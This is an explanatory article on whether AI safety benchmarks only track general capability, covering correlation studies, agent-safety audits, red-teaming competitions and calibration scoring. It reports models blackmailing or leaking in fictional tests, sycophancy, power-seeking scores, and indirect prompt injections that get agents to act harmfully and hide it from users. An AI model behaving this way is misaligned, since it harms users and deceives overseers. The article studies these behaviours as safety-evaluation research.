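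The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score. The signs of two figures are also in doubt, since the conference version of Ren and colleagues' study has positive figures for MACHIAVELLI and for chat models on BBQ's ambiguous questions.

On the tests that correlate highly with capability, a model scores well by giving correct or useful answers. Researchers use MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena to measure alignment with human preferences, but people prefer competent assistants. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, although only the chat models are trained for conversation. Experiments on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that know more than their supervisors, have used both GPQA and QuALITY. A model can score higher on either one by knowing more or reading better, even if the supervision has not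 improved. Even SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, correlated with capability at 0.72 among chat models.

A benchmark's overall correlation with capability can hide large differences between its parts. For chat models, the correlations for the five parts of ETHICS range from 0.39 for questions about duties to 0.75 for questions about which outcome is better. The five parts combined reach 0.82, more than any single part, probably because their individual quirks cancel out. HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up content, ranges from 0.18 on question answering to 0.89 on dialogue. A developer who reports only one part of such a benchmark can therefore choose how closely the result will follow capability.

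Some robustness tests follow general capability and others do not. Scores on ANLI and AdvGLUE correlate highly with capability, while scores on jailbreak tests correlate negatively. The alterations in AdvGLUE hardly affect its correlation, since the original language tasks correlate with capability at 0.62, slightly less than the altered versions. Tests of image classifiers show a similar split. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, correlates at 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to tiny alterations computed to mislead a classifier correlates at −0.42.

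Ren and colleagues describe this as a difference between static tests and dynamic attacks. That distinction fits the image classifiers but fits the language models less well, because the jailbreak prompts were transferred from attacks on other models and did not adapt to the model under test. A better explanation for the language models may be that ANLI requires correct answers, which take ability, while HarmBench requires refusals, which even a less capable model can give.

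An area's name is also a poor guide to whether its benchmarks follow capability. The three bias tests in the table have low correlations, but Winogender, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, correlates at 0.76, and the BBQ questions whose context supplies the answer correlate at 0.77. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge are more likely to follow capability than tests of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. The duty questions in ETHICS support the warning because they test knowledge but fall just under the 0.40 cutoff.

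WMDP's strongly negative correlation with capability follows from its design, because the benchmark counts a wrong answer about a dangerous subject as safer. The sycophancy test's design does not guarantee a negative correlation, but the more capable models did repeat the user's preferred answer more often, perhaps because it takes some skill to work out what a user would like to hear.

The high correlations barely change when training compute replaces the capability score, with ETHICS and MT-Bench staying at about 0.8. The weaker correlations are less stable. The three jailbreak correlations for chat models shrink to between −0.09 and −0.23, and CrowS-Pairs drops from 0.29 to 0.03. Part of the change may come from a difference in the set of models, since some of the chat models had no compute estimate. Even so, the 2024 figures are not enough to conclude that capability itself made chat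 models easier to jailbreak.

### What safety training changes

On HarmBench, a set of 410 behaviours that break laws or norms, scores correlate much more weakly with general capability among chat models than among base models. With human-written jailbreaks, the correlation is −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models.

Base models have not been trained to refuse requests, so whether an attack works on one depends largely on whether the model can understand the request and write a usable answer. Weak base models therefore look safe because they are incompetent. Chat models can also refuse, and how reliably they do so depends on what their developers trained them to refuse. These differences in training have little to do with capability, so they move the correlation with capability towards zero. The correlation also weakens when the request is not disguised, from −0.66 among base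 models to −0.18 among chat models.

These correlations don't show how often the attacks worked. The correlation for chat models could be near zero because they all resist attacks at random or because some developers trained refusals well and others badly.

Elsewhere the effect of post-training varies:

- On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, part of a suite called CyberSecEval 2, the correlation changes sign, from −0.20 to 0.40. More capable chat models refused more often.
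- On another part of the same suite, which counts safe suggestions, it becomes more negative, going from −0.49 to −0.86.
- On sycophancy and WMDP it barely moves.
- When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA's questions, the correlation for truthfulness drops from 0.75 to 0.33. If the answers must also be informative, it rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

Counting "I have no comment" as truthful explains the last pair of figures. A weak chat model can avoid falsehoods by saying little, but it needs knowledge to be both truthful and informative.

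In the conference version, Ren and colleagues want new safety benchmarks to have low capability correlations, but new safety methods to raise the correlations. If a training method makes refusals more reliable in more capable models, the problem will shrink as developers build stronger models, and researchers can work on something else. A rise from −0.20 to 0.40 is therefore good news about the training method, even though it makes the benchmark easier to use for safetywashing.

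A capability correlation can therefore go out of date even if the benchmark does not change. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers reassess their benchmarks as new training techniques come into use. In 2024 the difference between base and chat models was large enough to matter, and developers have since changed post-training a great deal, notably by adding much more reinforcement learning.

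### The 2026 audit of agent-safety tests

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July 2026, is the most detailed of the later measurements. Its authors wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety score. They ran four benchmarks with the official code and scoring:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Who or what scores it | Models with usable results |
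|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Decide whether a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe | 571 | Comparison with human-readable labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore instructions planted in the output of a tool | 300 | Fixed rules | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Refuse, or fail to complete, harmful tasks with several steps | 44 | Another language model | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignore planted instructions while working in a simulated workplace | 100 | The final state of the simulation | 5 |

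Nine organisations released the 22 models in 2024 and 2025: six came from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. Each model was tested at most once on each benchmark. Only 18 completed all of the first three benchmarks, and only five have AgentDojo results, which is too few to support a conclusion. The capability measure was the composite of MMLU and GPQA.

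The auditors also measured three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 ordinary customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information over 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The third was how safely the model responded to 50 forbidden requests under each of three published jailbreak templates. The auditors oriented every score so that higher means better or safer.

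R-Judge's correlation with MMLU depends heavily on which score is used. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe and harmless records that a model labels correctly, correlates at +0.71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels as harmless, correlates at only +0.16, even though both scores come from the same answers. When the auditors left out one organisation at a time, the first correlation stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 and the second between 0.04 and 0.32, so no single developer's models produce the difference.

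Specificity probably correlates weakly with capability because it depends on how readily a model flags records as unsafe. GPT-4.1 recognised 61 percent of the harmless records, and its balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies that it caught about 91 percent of the unsafe ones. Mistral-Nemo, a much weaker model, recognised 80 percent of the harmless records but caught only about 46 percent of the unsafe ones. Its specificity is higher because it flags fewer records. Balanced accuracy largely cancels out this tendency and measures how well a model tells the two kinds of record apart, which depends on reading and reasoning. Specificity's low correlation with capability is therefore no evidence that it is the better measure of safety.

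The other two benchmarks follow capability less closely. Across the 18 shared models, the scores listed in the audit have a rank correlation with GPQA of about 0.1 for AgentHarm and 0.3 for InjecAgent, using the GPQA results that developers reported rather than the auditors' own. An incompetent agent can look safe on AgentHarm, as Llama-3.1-8B may have done. Stronger models may refuse more reliably but complete more of the task when they do comply, and these opposite effects could partly explain AgentHarm's low correlation.

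For the three outside outcomes, the auditors report these correlations with the composite, and they later repeated two of them on a wider panel:

| Outcome | First panel | Wider panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ordinary tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Safety under jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
| Avoidance of blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

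The composite measures capability in the sense that it predicts success on ordinary tasks, but it predicts neither kind of safety well. The correlation in the first panel might mean that more capable models are more willing to blackmail, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models that the auditors added for this outcome. For jailbreaks, the wider panel's interval runs from +0.03 to +0.60, which suggests a positive relation, though perhaps a very weak one. The auditors cannot rule out that the change between panels is due to chance in either case.

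Averaging across developers hides opposite trends. Among Anthropic's five models and OpenAI's eight, the more capable ones tended to be safer on both outcomes, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.71. Among the four models from each of Meta, Google and Mistral, the more capable ones tended to be less safe on both. Correlations over four or five models can easily arise by chance, but the differences between individual models are hard to dismiss. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaking in 99, 70 and 19 percent of decisions, which their nearly equal composite scores would not have helped to predict. Some of the difference between developers could still come from planning or tool use, which the composite leaves out.

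Scores on the agent-safety benchmarks also correlate weakly or negatively with one another. R-Judge specificity correlates at +0.30 with InjecAgent and at +0.02 with AgentHarm, while InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlate at −0.33. *Safety, or Just Capability?* describes a study by Li and colleagues (2026) as its closest predecessor. That study catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks, compared four of them on 12 models, and also found low agreement. Three of the four were InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, so the two studies overlap heavily and don't separately confirm the pattern for agent-safety benchmarks in general.

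One would expect low agreement if the benchmarks test different things. A model can recognise danger in someone else's record without ignoring a planted instruction or refusing a criminal request. Capability benchmarks, by contrast, correlate strongly even across subjects, so a developer can usually replace one with another and get a similar ranking. With these safety benchmarks, which model ranks as safest depends largely on the choice of benchmark.

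### Government tests and public competitions

Governments and companies have also collected data on attacks by people, who can adapt their attacks to a model in ways that a fixed set of prompts cannot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from a public competition on agent security. It gives an R² of 0.097, so a straight-line fit accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The correlation is about 0.31 in size, but R² doesn't show its direction, so the more capable models may have been either slightly harder or slightly easier to attack.

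The institute found no strong evidence for its earlier idea that more capable systems might resist attacks better even without extra safeguards. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, experts took ten minutes to find a general method of getting one system to answer forbidden biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the other. They succeeded with every system that the institute tested.

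That comparison does not separate effort from capability, because the two systems may have differed in both. Comparisons within one model are more convincing. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the same model can be much harder to break on biological misuse than on other harmful requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other requests. General capability cannot explain this thirtyfold difference, because the model is the same. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, and some of their safeguards, such as separate programs that monitor conversations, cover only certain subjects.

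The institute held its competition with Gray Swan AI, which runs public red-teaming contests. Their paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports attack success rates near 100 percent across many models and settings. The paper, the institute's R², and the figure in Davies's talk all draw on this competition, so they count as one measurement.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. To win, the attacker usually had to get the agent to take a harmful action and leave no trace of it in its reply to the user. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools,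 write code or operate a computer through its screen.

Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPQA scores had a correlation of −0.31 with attack success, or +0.31 if attack success is reversed so that higher means safer. With 13 models, this is not statistically significant (p = 0.3). The usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.3 to +0.7 for the reversed correlation, so there could be no relation or a fairly strong one.

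Comparing individual models is again more informative than the correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85 percent on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. Within Anthropic's family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models, with rates of 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5. Amazon's two Nova models show the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

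The contest has two weaknesses as a test of that conclusion. First, participants chose which models to attack and could reuse methods that had worked elsewhere, so the models did not face identical attacks. But the organisers hid the models' names, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers. The organisers later ran the same collection of successful attacks against all the models and got a broadly similar ranking. Second, the organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models but took nearly all the GPQA scores from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI tested some of those models with reasoning on, the scores overstate how capable they were during the contest.

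### What has held since 2024

Tests that require a model to judge correctly still seem to follow capability. R-Judge's balanced accuracy follows it much as ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores did, although R-Judge concerns agents' actions and the models tested are newer. GPQA supports the same point, since Ren and colleagues examined it as a safety benchmark in 2024 and all the later studies use it to measure capability.

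Resistance to attack still does not follow capability closely. The two estimates from competitions and both of the audit's jailbreak figures are below 0.40 in absolute value. The direction may have changed, since Ren and colleagues found correlations from −0.28 to −0.43 for chat models, while the later figures with a known sign lie between +0.08 and +0.34. One possible reason is that the companies with the strongest models have invested heavily in safeguards. Another is that the 2024 panel contained only open-weight models, while the later panels include closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both capable and comparatively hard to attack. Adding such models would raise the correlation even if nothing had changed over time. The attacks also differ, so these figures are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

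None of the later studies described here reran MT-Bench, ETHICS, TruthfulQA, QuALITY, ANLI, RuLES, WMDP, or the bias and sycophancy tests, which make up most of the 2024 table. The results for QuALITY and TruthfulQA are among the safer ones to carry forward, because reading a long passage or recognising a misconception still takes ability. Both benchmarks would probably follow capability in any panel with a wide range of models, at least until the scores bunch up near the top. The figure for TruthfulQA should not be carried over to newer honesty tests such as MASK, which is meant to detect lying and not just error.

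WMDP's negative correlation with capability probably persists too. The UK AI Security Institute found that models scored well below biologists with doctorates on its open-ended questions in 2022 and well above them in 2025. This trend over time doesn't measure correlation with capability, but it shows that models have continued to gain knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The correlation could weaken if developers learn to remove dangerous material from the training data without losing the rest, and the institute reports early evidence that this can work.

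The capability correlations for bias and sycophancy benchmarks are the riskiest to reuse. These benchmarks measure tendencies, which developers can change in post-training without making a model more or less capable. In 2024, the correlations for CrowS-Pairs and for BBQ's ambiguous questions each already had opposite signs in base and chat models. Sycophancy had almost the same correlation in both groups, but that shows only that post-training at the time had not changed it. These correlations should be recomputed on current models before they are cited.

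## How far a measured correlation can be trusted

Ren and colleagues computed their 2024 correlations for chat models from 26 models. A different 26 would have given different correlations, and with so few models the differences could be large. This sampling error is the easiest problem to quantify. Other problems come from how the analyst scores the test, which models the analyst includes, and what else changed as models became more capable.

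### The interval around a correlation

To get an approximate 95 percent interval, an analyst converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose error is easy to estimate:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). The analyst takes the values 1.96 standard errors below and above z and converts both to correlations with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). For a correlation of 0.40 and 26 models, z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.209. The interval for z runs from 0.015 to 0.832, and the interval for the correlation from 0.01 to 0.68. Rank correlations vary slightly more than ordinary ones, so "roughly 0 to 0.7" is a fair reading.

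| Models in the panel | Approximate 95% interval for a measured 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.51 to 0.89 |
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 |
| 26 | 0.01 to 0.68 |
| 41 | 0.11 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.30 to 0.49 |

This makes a cut-off at 0.40 hard to apply. With 26 models, the interval lies entirely on one side of 0.40 only if the measured correlation is above about 0.68 or below about 0.01. ETHICS, at 0.82, is clearly above the cut-off, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.92. The bias test Discrim-Eval counts as low at 0.33, but its interval runs from −0.07 to 0.64. CrowS-Pairs (0.29) and the RuLES red-team suite (0.16) also have intervals that extend past 0.40. The three jailbreak correlations are clearly below the cut-off, but only the most negative, −0.43, has an interval that excludes zero.

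Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every model as an independent observation. Eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, and another five are Llama models from Meta. Models from one developer share much of their training data and safety training, so these 26 models provide less information than 26 unrelated ones would.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, after adjustment for capability. The formula gives an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. When the auditors resampled whole developers with replacement and recomputed the correlation for every possible draw, the interval widened to 0.17 to 0.97.

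Longer tests would not make the ranking of models much more reliable. The auditors split each test in half at random and compared the models' scores on the two halves. For every test with enough items to resample, the halves' agreement was at least 0.96 after correction, so the choice of questions had little effect on the ranking. The test of blackmail and leaking was less consistent, as its two scenarios agreed only moderately (0.70 after correction). The auditors ran each model only once per test, so they could not estimate how much scores would change on a second run.

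### Correlations that disappeared on larger panels

Several results in the same audit looked interesting on a small panel of models but weakened when more models were added. For example, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless records were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

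The auditors then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is about the share expected from two unrelated rankings of seven models. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.64 across seven models runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so calculating it at the time would have shown how uncertain the result was.

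When the auditors dropped one developer at a time from the larger panel, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. They conclude that neither the early negative figure nor the later one near zero is stable.

A confidence interval does not always show that a correlation is unreliable. R-Judge specificity correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, the general knowledge test, on the first nine models, but at only 0.16 on twenty. The approximate interval for the nine-model correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.97, well above 0.16. Such intervals assume that models are sampled at random, which they are not. Analysts often start with the models that are easiest to run, and these may resemble each other in ways that later additions do not.

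A measured correlation can also shift back and forth as models are added. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was about −0.45 on the audit's original 21 models, +0.54 on the first six added later, and +0.01 on the next thirteen. Anyone who had stopped after the first six additions might have reported that the relation had reversed in newer models.

The auditors limited the damage by writing down a rule before each stage. They decided to drop one promising correlation, between R-Judge specificity and the blackmail test, if it fell below 0.30 on a larger panel. It fell from 0.41 to 0.23, and they dropped it. This is a good practice, although they acknowledge that nobody outside the team can confirm when they wrote the rules.

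### One study, two versions, opposite signs

The two published versions of the study by Ren and colleagues disagree about whether more capable models seek power less or more. In the conference version, Ren and colleagues report positive correlations for MACHIAVELLI, the text adventure games. In the longer version of December 2024, Ren and colleagues report negative ones of almost the same size. These are the figures for chat models:

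| Test | Conference version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | +0.46 | −0.46 |
| MACHIAVELLI, harm to others' well-being | +0.48 | −0.50 |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | +0.29 | −0.37 |
| CrowS-Pairs | +0.18 | +0.29 |
| Discrim-Eval | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| ETHICS, questions about duties | +0.41 | +0.39 |
| ETHICS, all parts | +0.80 | +0.82 |
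| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Sycophancy | −0.73 | −0.67 |

Both versions state that a positive correlation means more capable models are safer. Both also indicate that the researchers negated the MACHIAVELLI score, which counts harmful behaviour, so that a higher score means a safer model. The conference version says explicitly that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable. Neither version mentions the correlation's change of sign.

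The different set of models is not enough to explain the change. The conference version lists 22 chat models, and the longer version adds four (Mixtral 8x22B, Falcon 180B, DBRX and the smallest Qwen-1.5). If the original 22 kept their order on both scores and the four new models ranked wherever they would lower the correlation most, the correlation for power-seeking would fall from 0.46 to −0.12, and the one for BBQ from 0.29 to −0.22. Both published values are lower still. Some charts in the conference version show more than 22 models, in which case fewer were added and their effect could have been even smaller. The capability score also changed, from fourteen tests to twelve, but the results for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and sycophancy barely moved, so the models' capability ranks cannot have changed much.

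That leaves the safety scores. For MACHIAVELLI, the matching sizes suggest that one of the two analyses has the score the wrong way round, perhaps because someone negated it twice or not at all. BBQ is harder to explain because its correlation for base models is positive in both versions (0.25 and 0.31), so reversing the score for every model would not produce the published figures. The chat models may have been scored differently, but this is a guess.

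The sign affects what a reader would do with the result. If the correlation is +0.46, power-seeking seems to shrink as models improve, and MACHIAVELLI lies above the 0.40 cut-off. If it is −0.46, power-seeking grows with capability and deserves more research. Neither figure should support a decision until someone reruns the tests.

An analyst can catch this kind of error by scoring an artificial model that is obviously safe or unsafe. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, a program that always answers that the context doesn't give enough information should get the best possible score. On MACHIAVELLI, a program that always takes the option that gains the most power should score near the bottom on the power measure. If either score is reversed, that benchmark's correlation will have the wrong sign. Publishing every model's score along with the correlation would let readers check this themselves.

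Smaller changes can alter a benchmark's classification when its correlation is near the cut-off. Discrim-Eval and the duty questions in ETHICS both count as low in the longer version but not in the conference version, although neither correlation moved by more than 0.07.

### When safety training improves along with capability

Newer models are usually more capable and come from developers who have put more work into safety training. A safety score may therefore rise with capability even if capability does not cause the increase.

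Suppose capability and the amount of safety training each correlate at 0.8 with release date, and nothing else connects the two. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A benchmark that perfectly measured only the effects of safety training would therefore have a capability correlation of 0.64. An analyst who applied the cut-off would mistake it for a measure of capability and reject it.

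In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the reader who had asked about plain averages objected that the correlation seems to describe AI's progress to date more than the benchmark itself. For example, if developers start removing knowledge of weapons from their newest models, tests of such knowledge will begin to show a positive correlation between safety and capability.

The author who replied agreed that a correlation does not show any intrinsic or causal link, and that it depends on the chosen models and capability tests. The author thought the method made most sense within a class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. The team saw the figures as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow.

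Confounding matters less to a funder who wants to know whether a problem will shrink in the ordinary course of business, because the funder can count ordinary safety training as part of that. The cause of a higher score matters much more when judging a developer's claim. If the score rose because the developer trained the model better, the developer deserves the credit, even if scores on that benchmark correlate highly with capability across the industry.

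Base models have had no training in refusals or honesty, so if a benchmark also correlates with capability among them, improvements in safety training cannot explain the correlation. ETHICS and TruthfulQA both correlate with capability at 0.70 among base models, and QuALITY at 0.91, so the main conclusion about these tests still holds. This check works less well for tests of refusal.

An analyst can also adjust for release date, using the same method of ranks and residuals that removes the effect of capability from two safety scores. This works only if some models of similar age differ widely in capability, so a panel with both small and large models from each year is more informative than one with only each year's best models.

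### How the choice of models can lower the figure

The reader also pointed out that anyone who wants a low correlation can get one by adding models with a lot of safety training. In the example with six invented models, the ethics quiz had a capability correlation of 0.94. Suppose the quiz's maker adds a seventh, tiny model that is the least capable but gets the highest quiz score because it was specially trained on ethics questions. The sum of squared rank differences rises from 2 to 44, and the correlation for the same quiz questions falls to 1 − 264/336, or 0.21, which counts as low.

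Narrowing the range of capability has a similar effect and can easily happen by accident. If safety scores follow capability along a straight line with the same scatter throughout, then

new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the new panel's spread in capability divided by the old one's. A correlation of 0.80 drops to 0.55 when the spread halves and to 0.32 when it falls to a quarter. A developer who compares only leading models may therefore find a low correlation for a test that would follow capability closely across a wider panel. Two studies can disagree about a benchmark for this reason alone. An analyst should publish the range of capability scores and compare correlations only between panels with similar ranges.

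Models can also drop out of the analysis for reasons related to capability. On InjecAgent, weaker models more often produced output that the scoring program could not read. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted 32 percent of the attacks on those items. Counting every unusable output as a successful attack lowers the figure to 12 percent, and counting them all as safe raises it to 74 percent. Ignoring such failures, or excluding the models that produce them, could therefore change the correlation. The paper's qualitative conclusions held under all three ways of handling unusable output.

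### Correlations within one developer

The advice to stay within one family is sound in principle, since models from one developer have more similar safety training. The audit's figures for each developer with at least four models show why it is hard to follow:

| Developer | Capability and safety under jailbreaks | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
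| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 | |

Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, and 18 of these give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Meta's two figures are therefore what one would expect from chance. Even OpenAI's 0.59, from the largest group, has an interval of roughly −0.20 to +0.91.

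The weighted averages are more useful. They are close to the correlations across all developers together (−0.16 for blackmail and leaking, +0.34 for jailbreaks), so differences between developers do not seem to have created the overall correlations. An analyst should still publish the separate figures beside the average, because the average can hide opposite trends.

Time still confounds a correlation measured across a single developer's models. OpenAI changed its safety training between releases, and its newer models also tend to be more capable. A cleaner comparison uses models of several sizes that a developer released together and trained with the same recipe. The eight Qwen-1.5 chat models come close. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but analysing several such families separately and then averaging the results would address both the confounding and the small sample.

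### A routine for checking a correlation

Most of these checks need no new test runs, only the table of scores.

1. **Fix the panel first.** Before looking at the safety scores, write down which models to include and what would justify excluding one. Then check the direction of the score with an artificial model.
2. **Report the interval with the correlation.** Use the formula for a quick answer. If several models share a developer, resample whole developers instead.
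3. **Leave out one model at a time.** Recompute the correlation each time and report the lowest and highest results. This finds single models with a large influence, like the specially trained one in the quiz example. It does not replace the interval. For jailbreaks, the audit's correlation of 0.34 across 41 models stayed between 0.30 and 0.39 when the auditors removed any one model, while its interval ran from 0.03 to 0.60.
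4. **Leave out one developer at a time.** A correlation that changes sign when one company's models disappear mostly describes that company.
5. **Leave out one capability test at a time.** Recompute the capability scores from the remaining tests, and then the correlation.
6. **Recompute when a new generation of models appears.** Report the result for the new models alone as well as for the whole panel, because the old models can hide a change.

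For the fifth check, Ren and colleagues removed one capability test at a time in the conference version and found mostly small effects, the largest from removing BBH among chat models. But they reported changes in the capability scores, not in the safety correlations. Some scores changed by more than 100 percent, which can happen to any model whose score is close to zero.

In a more informative analysis, they split the capability tests into mathematics, knowledge and common sense, and computed correlations for each separately. AdvGLUE, the test with altered text, correlated at 0.37 with mathematics and 0.71 with knowledge. Discrim-Eval correlated at 0.46 with knowledge and 0.26 with common sense. Whether each of these tests falls above or below the cut-off therefore depends on the kind of capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA stay above 0.60 for all three kinds, and the tests of hazardous knowledge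 stay below −0.60.

If the interval and all the recomputed figures lie on the same side of 0.40, the analyst can call the correlation high or low with some confidence. Otherwise the accurate label is "undetermined", which will be common with a panel of 26 models.

Even a label assigned with confidence can become outdated as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes in a footnote that TruthfulQA scores seemed to follow scale less closely among weaker models than they did by 2024, and predicts that sycophancy scores will change in the same way. If that prediction is right, a developer could eventually improve its score on a sycophancy test just by releasing a larger model, even though scores got worse with capability in 2024.

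## Questions and scoring rules that leave capability out

Changing the scoring rule can move a benchmark's correlation with capability from nearly 1 to nearly 0, even if the models and their answers stay the same. Benchmark makers can also write questions on which extra knowledge gives a model little advantage. Ren and colleagues recommend building these controls for capability into the benchmark, because researchers tend to ignore norms about how to use benchmarks. For example, early studies of how well image classifiers handle corrupted images used scores that controlled for capability, but later work moved towards scores that correlate more closely with it.

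### Two scores for the same confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and a few lines of algebra separate them. Take all the questions on which a model states confidence c, and let a be the share of them that it answers correctly. Each right answer contributes (1 − c)² and each wrong answer c², so the average for these questions is

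a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = c² − 2ac + a

Adding and subtracting a² turns this into

(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Averaging over all the questions in the test gives

Brier score = average of (c − a)² + average of a(1 − a)

The first average measures calibration, and its square root is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a perfect score, however well or badly calibrated the model is.

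Suppose model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly and always reports 60 percent confidence, while model B answers 90 percent correctly and always reports 99 percent confidence.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration part, (c − a)² | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Refinement, a(1 − a) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.098 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.09 |

B has the better Brier score but the worse calibration. B would keep its lead however overconfident it was, because even with full confidence on every question, its Brier score would rise only to 0.10.

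Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. On MMLU, chat models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with their Brier scores but only 0.20 with their RMS calibration errors, with both error measures reversed so that higher means better. For image classifiers, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.15. A developer who chose the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" after every increase in accuracy.

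Replacing the Brier score with another strictly proper score would not help. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the true probabilities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that all such scores split in a similar way.

### What calibration error misses

Calibration error ignores whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows this by splitting refinement further. If A is the model's overall accuracy, then

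refinement = A(1 − A) − average of (a − A)²

The last term, called resolution, is large when the model is right much more often at some confidence levels than at others. Model A has no resolution because its confidence is always 60 percent. Suppose another model is also right 60 percent of the time, but its confidence is 90 percent on half the questions and 30 percent on the rest, and it is right on exactly 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Both models have zero calibration error, but only the second model's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check. Its Brier score is 0.15, against 0.24 for model A.

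A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe procedures that guarantee calibration whatever the outcomes, and they conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration.

*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) shows how relying on calibration error alone can favor a method that makes classifiers less accurate. An earlier study had recommended a method of adjusting image classifiers' confidence because it gave the lowest calibration error. Resin re-examined it on seven classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut average calibration error by about 86 percent, but accuracy fell from 95.1 to 89.0 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 48.3 percent. The Brier score more than doubled on both sets, so checking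 it would have revealed the problem.

A researcher comparing methods on a single model can use the Brier score and report its components. Calibration error is better for comparing models of different capability, with accuracy published beside it.

Capability can still affect calibration error if every model is overconfident. If a model gives 100% confidence for every answer, its calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, so its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises. Using hard questions reduces this problem only if some models lower their stated confidence on them more than others do.

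### What a model knows and what it does

Another way to leave capability out is to test what a model does instead of what it knows. ETHICS scores rise with capability, while scores for avoiding sycophancy fall. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises the morally accepted answer, which a better-informed model can do more reliably. A sycophancy test checks whether a model gives the answer the user wants, which it may do even when it knows the right answer.

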